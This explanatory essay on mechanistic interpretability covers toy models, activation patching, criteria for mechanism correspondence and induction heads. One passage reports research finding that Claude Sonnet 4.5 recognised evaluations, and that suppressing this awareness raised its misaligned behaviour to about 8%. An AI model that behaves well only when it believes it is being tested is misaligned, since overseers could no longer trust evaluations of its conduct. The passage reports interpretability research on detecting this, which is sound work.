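# Choosing toy models that preserve the mechanism you want to study

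## Toy models, mechanisms and the terms needed to compare them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, using its weights and internal states as well as its behaviour. Its main subjects, large language models, have billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which is too many for anyone to follow at once. Researchers therefore often begin with a toy model, which can be a network of one or two layers, an artificial dataset with a known rule behind it, or both together. What they can learn from it about a large model depends on whether the two produce the behaviour in the same way. To test that, they first need to define "in the same way".

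### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The cuts differ between models, and one version of Llama 3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), and the model keeps one running vector for every position in the text. This running vector is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

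Every layer reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If x₀ is the vector for the token itself, the vector after L layers is

x_L = x₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L),

leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and any later layer can read what any earlier layer wrote. Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can take the sum apart and ask what each component put in.

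Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from that position and every earlier one; a mask blocks the later ones. The better a key matches the query, the higher its score. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head also computes a "value" vector for each position, takes their weighted average, and adds a transformed version of it to the residual stream at the current position. The query and key weights determine where a head reads, while the value and output weights determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are completely separable. For instance, two heads could both read from the previous token, with one copying the identity of the word and the other only its part of speech.

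The other component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons (typically four for each dimension of the residual stream), applies a simple non-linear function to each, such as "replace negative numbers with zero", and projects the result back down. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which attention routes information between positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

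The order of layers matters because a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on this, so a one-layer model cannot form them.

After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. During training, a program runs the model on text, compares these probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every update, so a weight stays large only if updates from the data keep enlarging it. Weight decay matters for grokking, in which a network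 starts to succeed on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data.

### Simplifying the network, the data, or both

The term "toy model" came to AI from physics. The simplest Ising model of a magnet includes only interactions between neighbouring atoms, yet it reproduces the abrupt loss of magnetism above a critical temperature. Ziming Liu, a physicist and AI researcher, uses this example in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (February 2026) and notes that physicists can simplify the model but not the data, which come from nature, whereas AI researchers can design both. Liu therefore writes "Model = Network + Data" and treats the complexity of the network and the complexity of the data as separate choices.

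That gives four combinations. A small transformer that learns only to add numbers modulo a prime (clock arithmetic) is a simple network on simple data. Much of machine-learning theory studies this combination because theorems need strong assumptions about both the network and the data.

Liu's example of a complex network on simple data is *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which trained GPT-type models on invented grammars. The data are simple in the sense that the researchers wrote every rule and can check the model against it. But the sentences can run to hundreds of tokens, with local ambiguities that a parser can resolve only by keeping track of many partial analyses.

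Liu describes fitting a simple network to complex data as the traditional business of science. For example, if a network with a built-in symmetry fits some measurements well, that suggests the data have that symmetry. Interpretability researchers use the same combination to get a network small enough to understand. The transformers that Elhage and colleagues analyzed had at most two layers and no MLPs. GPT-3, by contrast, has 96 layers that alternate attention with MLPs and was trained on broad text, so both its network and its data are complex. Liu counts every combination except a complex network on complex data as a toy model.

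By that definition, a full-sized GPT trained on an invented grammar is a toy model, which stretches ordinary usage. The advantage is that researchers must specify whether they simplified the network, the data or both. In one project that Liu supervised, an image generator behaved oddly on a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. A student reproduced the behavior with a tiny network trained on two-dimensional points, but could not tell whether the cause was the same. Liu advised going back to the large network and simplifying only the data, to one photograph per class.

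Interpretability research on language models mainly uses three kinds of toy model. One is the toy language model, a transformer with one to four layers trained on ordinary text, as larger models are. It accepts the same prompts as a large model, so researchers can compare the two directly. Its training data also have the uneven statistics of real language.

A synthetic task replaces real text with examples generated by a known rule, such as modular addition or an invented grammar. The researcher then knows the right answer to every input and can make as many examples as the experiment needs. But any part of the behaviour that depends on the statistics of real text may disappear.

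Hand-specified feature models drop the task of predicting text altogether. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its internal vectors. The researcher lists abstract features, sets how often each occurs and how much it matters, and trains a very small network to store and recover them. Such models are the main tool for studying superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Training finds the weights in these models, but in a few studies researchers write them by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recommends such handmade networks for testing interpretability tools, because the correct explanation is known in advance.

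### Same output, different mechanism

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the way a network's activations (its internal values on a given input) and the operations on them are organised to produce a particular behaviour. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes a more general definition from the philosopher of science Stuart Glennan, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon. Both definitions tie a mechanism to one behaviour, so a language model has many mechanisms, such as one for completing a repeated phrase and another (perhaps overlapping) for recalling a capital city. Researchers usually describe a mechanism as a circuit, meaning a set of heads, MLPs or features together with the connections that carry information between them.

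Matching behaviour is weak evidence that two systems share a mechanism. For example, bubble sort and counting sort both turn the list 3, 1, 2, 1 into 1, 1, 2, 3, but they do it differently. Bubble sort goes along the list comparing neighbours and swaps any pair in the wrong order, which gives 1, 2, 1, 3 after one pass and 1, 1, 2, 3 after a second. Counting sort never compares two items. It counts how often each value occurs (two 1s, one 2, one 3) and writes out each value that many times, from smallest to largest. The two procedures agree on every list of 1s, 2s and 3s, so comparing their outputs on such lists can't distinguish them.

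Interfering halfway through the sort distinguishes bubble sort from counting sort. Changing the first number in bubble sort's list from 1 to 2 after the first pass makes the final output 1, 2, 2, 3, which still has four items. Raising counting sort's tally of 1s from two to three makes the output five items long. Some differences can also be measured from outside. Bubble sort makes more swaps on a badly jumbled list, while counting sort does the same work whatever the order, and a counting sort with only three tallies cannot count a 4. A signature of a mechanism is a measurable consequence of this kind, which a researcher can look for in another system.

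Neural networks can perform the same task using different procedures. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six transformers by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two find duplicates by counting. The researchers then generated 100 variants of each transformer that kept its procedure. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, and accuracy did not separate the sorters from the counters. Sun and Toneva also scored pairs of procedures by whether their networks' internal representations could be told apart, with scores near 1 meaning they were indistinguishable. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

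A faithful reduction is a toy model that produces the behaviour by the same mechanism as the full-scale model. A full-scale model is a language model trained on broad text for general use. Researchers need access to the weights, so most tests use open models of about 1 to 10 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. At a coarse enough level, all sorting procedures are identical. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), for example, builds a step-by-step causal model of bubble sort and then reduces it to a map from unsorted lists to sorted ones. At the finest level, individual weights, two training runs of the same small network will hardly ever match. To make a useful claim of sameness, a researcher has to choose a level between these extremes and state it. The claim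 should also allow for differences in model size, since large models can use more components than small ones to carry out the same procedure.

Even with the level fixed, the evidence may not single out one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed the standard causal tests on the same network. If this happens in networks that small, then a toy model and a language model can both pass a test for some algorithm without this establishing that they share a mechanism.

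Sun and Toneva also tried their measure on real language models, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Models resembled others in their own family (average scores of 0.73 for Pythia and 0.92 for GPT-2) much more than they resembled models in the other family (0.13). The researchers infer that, for this task, interpreting the Pythia model with 160 million parameters is enough to interpret the one with 2.8 billion. That would save work, though the experiment relied on circuits that other researchers had already traced in the models. The low score between families suggests that a small model may be a poor stand-in for a larger one from a different family.

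### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation is one of the two main experiments for finding mechanisms. It removes or neutralises a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, then measures the effect on the behaviour being studied. If the behaviour collapses, it depended on that component for the inputs tested.

Showing that a behaviour depends on a component doesn't establish what the component does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the processor of an early games console, removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A smaller group stopped only one game. These transistors carry out small generic operations, such as addition,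 that one game needed and the others did not, so it would be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Ablating a head can also have a misleadingly weak effect. Some language models have backup heads, which take over when the head that normally does a job is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a case in which the backup offset about 70% of the ablation's effect. This makes the ablated head look less important than it is, though they add that the remaining 30% is usually still large enough to notice.

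Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal state, and inserts it at the matching place while the model processes a second prompt. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they insert the layer-20 state from the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the completion becomes "Paris", so that state carried enough information to change the city.

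Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. Both of these prompts ask for a city, so the experiment can't detect any parts of the model that register that the answer should be a city. Heimersheim and Nanda use this limit by varying the second prompt. A prompt about the Louvre isolates the landmark, and an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt isolates the language.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a state from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the state is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the model needs that state. If the behaviour requires two heads to be active together, restoring either one alone has no effect, but disrupting either one breaks the behaviour. A researcher who only restored heads one at a time could therefore miss both.

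Patching one place at a time also does not generally show whether an effect would survive a change elsewhere. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this on a much-studied pair of linked heads in GPT-2 small, a model of about 0.1 billion parameters. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of 2.6% of its typical size, so the usual assumption that the effect would survive held up well in this case. They treat the result as exploratory, and the test covers one connection in one small model.

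To support a claim about a whole mechanism, researchers test the circuit as a unit. Removing it should destroy the behaviour, and keeping it while neutralising everything else should preserve the behaviour. Circuits seldom pass both tests cleanly while staying small enough to understand. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. The explanation can be closer to complete in a very small network. Comparing a toy model with a language model therefore often means comparing a fairly full explanation with a partial one, and the unexplained part of the larger model may contain a second mechanism for the same behaviour.

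## Deciding what the toy model must preserve

### Whether to build one at all

A toy model takes little compute to train and is easy to analyze, but its builder must also show that the findings apply to other networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has given two reasons for thinking toy language models are worth this effort. First, small transformers may contain circuits that recur in larger ones, so a researcher who has worked out a circuit in a two-layer model knows what to look for in a model with dozens of layers. Researchers discovered induction heads this way. Second, toy models give researchers practice in reverse engineering. For example, the habit of treating the residual stream as the central object came out of work on very small transformers. Nanda was less sure of this second benefit because some techniques that work well in toy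 models work less well in larger ones.

Nanda guessed that lessons from toy models carry over often enough to justify a good deal of toy work, provided that researchers test how far each one carries over. Nanda has complained about detailed research proposals on toy models that never include checking a real language model, and considers this omission a crucial mistake. People who come to AI safety from theory and like elegant hypotheses are tempted to make it, but such hypotheses often fail in real models.

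The alternative is to keep the real model and narrow the prompts. Researchers traced the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small using only sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink (the indirect-object task). They didn't have to argue that the mechanism occurs in a language model, because they found it in one.

A component that seems to do one thing on narrow prompts may do something else on other text. In the comments on the essay *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, a co-author of Elhage and colleagues' framework recalled studying how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions. Interesting patterns and the beginnings of an explanation appeared at once, but the explanation failed on the full range of training text, where the components did other things, often as their main function. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety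 organisation, asked whether studying a real model on narrow prompts was any better than training a small model on the same prompts. The co-author replied that the small model might even be preferable. In a real model, many circuits probably share components, and the circuits that are inactive on the narrow prompts can mislead the researcher. In a toy model, researchers can study everything the network was trained to do, so their account is more likely to be true of that network, though it remains unclear how much it reveals about larger ones.

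The co-author described the arithmetic investigation as casual, so it is better as a warning than as evidence of how often narrow studies mislead. Toy models also can't answer some questions. The Redwood researcher pointed out that if a particular large model behaves strangely on some kind of prompt, someone has to look inside that model to find out why.

Nanda's team has since moved further from toy models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it gave up the goal of almost completely reverse-engineering networks and proposed to judge each project by a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks some larger safety goal. The paper's main example was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests but was recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted the direction in its activations that represented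 being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda observed that nobody could have studied this a year earlier because models had not been capable enough. Some toy models exist only because no real model yet shows the behaviour of interest, and that reason for using them disappears as models improve.

The team does not include toy models, or tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, among the settings it considers useful from many points of view, because they are so artificial that a researcher can easily spend months on quirks. It accepts that projects using them can be great but holds them to a higher standard, asking for a convincing goal and a convincing test. If the goal is to understand something, the test can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention. Toy-model researchers can meet this standard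 by predicting what an ablation will do in a full-scale model before they run it.

One commenter objected that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will prove useful, giving Newton and Darwin as examples. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest insights and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. But this dispute is about which questions are worth people's time. Even a toy model built purely out of curiosity needs to be tested against a full-scale model if its builder wants to draw conclusions about language models.

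Toy models still have a clear advantage when an experiment is impractical at full scale, such as training a network fifty times from different seeds or changing one statistic of its data while holding the rest fixed.

### A written record, made in advance

Toy models are easy to alter, so a researcher can keep adjusting one until the behaviour appears and then call whatever is inside "the mechanism". The researcher can guard against this by writing down four things before training: the behaviour and how to measure it, the proposed mechanism, the signs it should leave, and the result that would count as failure.

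*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) offers a good pattern for defining the behaviour. It defines each task by its inputs, expected outputs and a continuous metric, and pairs every prompt with a corrupted version that should change the answer. One prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the correct ending is a number above 32. The metric is the total probability of the endings 33 to 99 minus that of 00 to 32. In the corrupted prompt the war starts in 1701, so the endings 02 to 32 are also correct.

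The choice of metric deserves more thought than it usually gets. When a task has one right answer and one wrong one, Tigges and colleagues prefer to measure the difference between the two answers' raw scores (logits) rather than their probabilities, because logits may better expose components that push against the right answer. For in-context learning, researchers have measured both accuracy after a few worked examples and the improvement in prediction between early and late tokens, and the two can make different heads seem important.

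The description of the mechanism should name the parts, what each does and how they connect, in terms that could apply to a network with many more components. At least one of the signatures should be causal, and at least one should separate the proposed mechanism from a rival that would produce the same outputs. For the indirect-object task the record might look like this, with Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion parameters) as the full-scale model:

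| Entry | Indirect-object task |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model prefers "Mary" to "John". |
| Metric | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John", averaged over 70 such sentences. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" should reverse the preference. |
| Mechanism | Earlier heads register which name has occurred twice. Their output steers a later head, the "name mover", away from that name, so it attends to the other name and copies it. |
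| Signatures | At the last word, the name mover attends mostly to the unrepeated name. Ablating the earlier heads removes this preference. Ablating the name movers lowers the metric. |
| Failure | In the toy model, the name mover still picks the right name without the earlier heads. Or, in Pythia-2.8B, the proposed circuit on its own keeps less than 80% of the metric. |

The sentences, the metric and the 80% threshold follow Tigges and colleagues, who searched each model for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of its performance. Another threshold would be defensible, as long as the researcher picks it before seeing the result.

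This record would reveal a mistake that accuracy alone would not. A transformer with one layer and two attention heads, trained from scratch on a symbolic version of the task, can solve it perfectly. But the circuit in GPT-2 small passes information through several stages of heads, which a single layer cannot do. The small network reproduces the behaviour without the mechanism, so it would count as a failure in the table.

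A record can also be too specific. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training and found that the overall procedure for the indirect-object task stayed much the same over time and across sizes. However, individual heads gained and lost their roles, and larger models had larger circuits. "Copy suppression" heads, which lower the score of names that have already appeared, hurt performance in the original GPT-2 small circuit but help it in Pythia. If the record had specified head numbers, the size of the circuit or the contribution of every helper, these models would have failed to match it even though the main procedure had survived. But they all belong to one family, and Sun and Toneva found low similarity scores between Pythia and GPT-2 on this kind of sentence, which is a reason to name the family in the record too.

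### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

"The same mechanism" can therefore mean several kinds of resemblance, and the record should list the predicted ones. Sean Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) sets out five. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cell types by function, gene expression, timing and connections, even though no two brains match cell for cell.

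The minimum is functional correspondence, which means that components in both models fit the same definition of what they do, wherever they sit. Developmental correspondence means that they appear at a similar point in training, such as after two billion tokens. Positional correspondence concerns their layer, either its absolute number or its relative depth (halfway up, say). A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, since head 2 is no closer to head 1 than to head 4. Relational correspondence means that the components have similar connections in both models, such as a head of one type always taking input from a head of another type in an earlier layer. Configurational correspondence, the least explored, would mean that the components occupy similar regions in the space of possible weights.

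The table above defines the mechanism by what its components do and how they relate to each other. It specifies the order of the layers but not their exact positions, so a name mover in layer 9 of one model and layer 20 of another would still fit the definition. A researcher could also predict when components emerge during training, since Tigges and colleagues saw name movers emerge after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens at every model size they examined.

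Trott also asks which mechanisms are likely to recur, and draws two signs of a promising candidate from the success of induction heads. First, the mechanism is closely tied to what the model processes. Induction heads track sequences of tokens, which are the model's own units rather than a category that humans brought to the analysis, and this helps with the training objective of predicting the next token. Second, a concrete operation can extend to more abstract cases, for instance from matching identical tokens to matching tokens of the same type, so the mechanism might explain behaviour that people care about. Both signs rest largely on one success, so they are better for choosing among candidates than for arguing that a mechanism must be present.

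### The test on previous-token heads

To try out the framework, Trott chose about the simplest mechanism a transformer can have. A previous-token head (Trott's term is "1-back head") attends from each token to the one just before it. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) × [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n − 1)],

where A_h(i, j) is the attention that the head pays from token i to token j. A score of 1 would mean that the head always looks one token back and nowhere else.

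Trott computed these scores on ten English stories of about a thousand words each, for nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), at 16 checkpoints. In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in each model's highest score. Over training, the average correlation between scores was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and reached higher scores.

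The heads' position varied much more than their timing. Among the seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, the heads tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4. Across model sizes, their relative depth agreed only loosely, with some sign of a peak in the middle layers. For a mechanism like this one, a toy-model researcher would do better to predict when it will appear than where. But all the models came from one family and trained on the same data, so the study can't show whether the timing would be the same for a model with a different tokenizer or mix of text.

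A more serious limit is that Trott identified the heads by where they attend. In a later essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott calls this measure purely behavioural and says that establishing the heads' function would take a causal intervention. This caution is justified, because *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that certain attention patterns predicted which models in a large group would apply a particular rule to unfamiliar inputs, but ablating the heads showed that some types suppressed the rule their attention patterns had predicted.

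Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did carry out ablations, for a related behaviour. They looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous noun back to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb" or to "friendly" in "friendly lamb". They scored each model by how well the distances between its internal representations of the noun in different sentences matched people's ratings of how related the meanings were. In both the 14-million-parameter and the 410-million-parameter Pythia models, the score and the attention began to change sharply at around 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, so the developmental correspondence held again.

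The functional correspondence was weaker. When the researchers wrote "friendly sort of lamb", the small model's strongest candidate head shifted its attention to "of", which suggests that it was mainly following position. Only one of the small model's heads kept attending to "friendly". The larger model had several heads that kept attending to the clue despite the inserted words, and some that also did so when the clue was a verb or another noun. Ablating the chosen heads lowered the small model's score about 30 times as much as the larger model's. In the larger model's best-performing layer, ablation had no effect. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model, with 16 times as many heads, has more overlap between them.

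The researcher should therefore record the range of inputs over which the mechanism is supposed to work, because a toy model can contain a narrow version of what a larger model does more generally. For the causal signature, it is better to predict that ablating the chosen heads does more damage than ablating other heads from the same layers, which is the comparison Rivière and Trott made. The signature should not require the effect to be the same size in both models.

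### Objections to comparing mechanisms this way

One of the five objections Trott considers is that interpretability may be about individual models, as a biography is about one person, and so need not generalise. Trott answers that the field has mostly aimed at general findings, and that it would be far less manageable if every new model had to be studied from scratch. This describes what researchers hope for, but leaves open whether findings will actually generalise across networks. The objection does not apply to toy models, since hardly anyone wants to understand a two-layer transformer for its own sake.

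Generalising might also become unnecessary if software could quickly find the circuits in each new model. Trott replies that researchers would then have many circuit diagrams and would still need a vocabulary for describing their similarities. That is true, but fast automated analysis would still remove one of the main reasons for starting with a toy model.

Trott answers the complaint that previous-token heads are too simple and the set of models too narrow by saying that both choices were deliberate. If generalisation failed even here, there would be little hope for it elsewhere. The success therefore shows that generalisation holds in at least this simple case, but leaves largely open whether it would hold for a circuit with several stages.

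Trott thinks function is probably the only strictly necessary kind of correspondence, but values the other kinds as additional evidence. If two circuits do the same job, the case that they are one mechanism is stronger when they also emerge at the same time. Trott acknowledges that most developers release neither seeds nor checkpoints, but points to the Pythia and OLMo 2 models as exceptions and notes that a study of position or connections can do without checkpoints.

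### What philosophers of science add

Philosophers have long argued about why a drastically simplified model can explain anything. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* describes the usual answer, which is that the model is accurate about the causes that make a difference and distorts only what is irrelevant. The idea of a faithful reduction belongs to this tradition. Batterman and Rice (2014) disagree in *Minimal Model Explanations*, arguing that such a model explains because there is an account of why a whole class of systems will behave alike whatever their details, not because it shares features with the real system. The Ising model fits this description well, since physicists can show mathematically that many atomic details have no effect on how a magnet behaves near its critical temperature. Marc Lange's reply, *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015), argues that their proposal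 risks relying on common features after all.

Toy-model researchers can leave that dispute unsettled, because both sides require the omitted details to be irrelevant. Physicists can use a theory to identify the irrelevant details, but interpretability researchers have no comparable theory for language models and have to identify them by experiment. The record therefore needs a fifth entry, listing what the toy leaves out (such as MLPs or the uneven word frequencies of real text) and how the researcher will check that each omission is harmless, usually by restoring the omitted details one at a time.

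*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) distinguishes toy models embedded in an established theory from autonomous ones, which are not. Embedded models can, under certain conditions, show how a phenomenon actually comes about, while autonomous models sometimes show only how it could. Most toy models in interpretability are autonomous, so a researcher should at first claim only that a mechanism could produce the phenomenon, and claim that it does only after testing a full-scale model.

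## Choosing the architecture: induction heads

A written description of a mechanism narrows the choice of network, because some architectures cannot carry it out. For each step, the researcher asks what information the step needs, at which position in the text, and which component could have brought it there. The smallest network that meets these needs is the natural place to start.

Induction heads are the best-studied example. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. Two attention layers can do this without any MLPs, while a single layer would have to be very large.

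### Following the pattern through two layers

In this example, a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs processes the text "A B C A", preceded by a special start token. The vector e(B) represents the token B itself, and the vector p(A) means that the previous token was A. The two kinds of vector occupy different directions of the residual stream, so one position can hold both without confusion.

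The first-layer head is a previous-token head. At B, it attends to the previous token, A, and adds p(A) to the residual stream. It does the same at every position, whether or not the token recurs.

| Token | Residual stream after the first layer | Match with the query from the final A |
|---|---|---|
| start | e(start) + p(start) | weak |
| A | e(A) + p(start) | weak |
| B | e(B) + p(A) | strong |
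| C | e(C) + p(B) | weak |
| A | e(A) + p(C) | weak |

The second-layer head is the induction head. At the final A, it computes its query from e(A), while its keys come from the marks that the first head wrote. The score for position j is

score(j) = e(A)ᵀ W p(t_{j−1}),

where t_{j−1} is the token before position j, and W combines the head's query and key weights. Training shapes W so that the score is high when the two tokens are the same. Only B carries the mark p(A), so B receives most of the attention. The value and output weights then read e(B) from that position and raise the score of B as the next token.

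B's identity affects only what the head copies, not where it attends. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the later head's keys depend on the earlier head's output. When the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to the start token and contributes almost nothing.

The same weights work for any A and B, so the mechanism can be clearly identified by its behaviour on random tokens. Elhage and colleagues showed their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. A network relying on memorised word pairs would have failed, since random tokens don't follow the usual patterns of text.

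*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two single-head attention layers without MLPs are enough for this basic version. Trained networks can be more complicated. Redwood Research replaced the attention patterns in its own two-layer models with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to prediction survived. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% for the first head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches, otherwise to the first token) recovered only about 65%. Allowing the head to match two preceding tokens as well as one raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of its contribution unexplained even in a two-layer model.

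Elhage and colleagues also had to correct their account of how the heads in their two-layer model connect, because a software bug had hidden some of the connections. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also used a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The main connection, to the previous-token head, remained.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer network, the residual stream at each position contains only that position's token and perhaps its location. The head at the final A can find the earlier A because the tokens match, but it can only copy A from there. It could copy B by attending to B's position, but nothing there yet records that A came before B.

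Instead of induction heads, one-layer attention-only models mostly learn "skip-trigrams", rules of the form "if *keep* appeared earlier and the current word is *in*, then *mind* is likely". Elhage and colleagues found that these rules produce characteristic errors. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay", because it computes where to attend separately from what to copy. In special cases the rules can imitate induction. The tokenizer treats " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but splits "Ralph" without one into "R" and "alph". A one-layer head can learn to attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph", but it has to learn this for each name, whereas an induction head applies one rule to all of them.

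This argument concerns one particular architecture. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a more general limit. For each token in a sequence of length n, the network must output whatever followed that token's most recent earlier occurrence, or a special symbol if there was none. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision per number solves this task, then

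h × m × p ≥ c × n

for some constant c. The required size therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The proof turns the network into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of k bits, f₁ to f_k, and Bob has a number i. Alice sends Bob one message, after which Bob must name the i-th bit. Since Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, the message must contain at least k bits. Now arrange both people's information into the sequence

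e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

where e_i is a question mark at Bob's chosen place and every other e is 0. The symbol after the earlier question mark is exactly the bit Bob needs, so a network that solves the induction task also solves Bob's problem.

Alice and Bob both know the final question mark, so both can compute the query that each head uses there. A head's output is a weighted average over positions. Alice can therefore send Bob one average vector for all the f positions and one number for their total weight, and Bob can combine these with the e positions to get the head's output. For all heads, the message takes roughly h × m × p bits. It must contain at least k bits, and n is 2k + 1, which gives the bound.

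The theorem holds for any query, key and value functions, including ones that depend on position, and for any function applied to the result of attention, so an MLP after the attention layer would not help. Its main restriction is that the attention layer's input at each position depends only on that position's token and location. The network must also be right on every sequence of the given length, using an alphabet of just three symbols. By contrast, two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only logarithmically with n, as long as the vocabulary is no larger than n. Sanford and colleagues therefore describe the gap as exponential.

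The bound is loose, however, for networks of ordinary size. The small models that Anthropic trained in later work on induction heads had 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and texts of up to 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits per number, h × m × p is about 147,000, well above the length of the text, so the theorem alone does not rule out a one-layer solution. With enough capacity, attention could carry the whole sequence to the last position, where the output function could look up the answer. But in a standard attention-only model, the output function is only a linear unembedding, which cannot perform that lookup. Training results fit the simpler argument, since none of Anthropic's ordinary one-layer models formed induction heads.

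Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested directly whether the missing information was the obstacle. They altered the attention layer so that each key could blend in the key from the previous position:

k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1},

where training sets α separately for each head and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" lets a single layer match on the token before the one it copies, and it breaks the restriction on which the later theorem rests. One-layer models with smeared keys developed the improvement in prediction that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. What the mechanism requires is therefore a key that contains the previous token, and a second layer is merely the usual way to get one. This is a good general test of a minimal architecture. If supplying the missing ingredient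 by hand makes the behaviour appear in a smaller network, the researcher has probably identified the ingredient correctly.

The number of layers needed also depends on how broadly you define the mechanism. An induction head could match the last k tokens instead of just one, as Redwood's heads partly did. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) notes that earlier work needed three layers to cover every value of k with one head per layer, and proves that two layers can be enough.

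A two-layer network may not use its layers in the expected way, because first-layer heads can also affect the output directly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) checked this in a small transformer trained on a synthetic task. Ablating the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output, while leaving their effect on the second layer intact, lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the direct route had helped, possibly through skip-trigrams, so a researcher who examined only an early checkpoint would have described a different mechanism.

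### What the simplification left out

Elhage and colleagues removed MLPs partly because they had made little progress in understanding them, and called this a major weakness of the work. They also removed biases and layer normalisation, but considered this a superficial change because both can largely be absorbed into neighbouring weights. MLPs contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so analysing attention alone can explain less than the remaining third.

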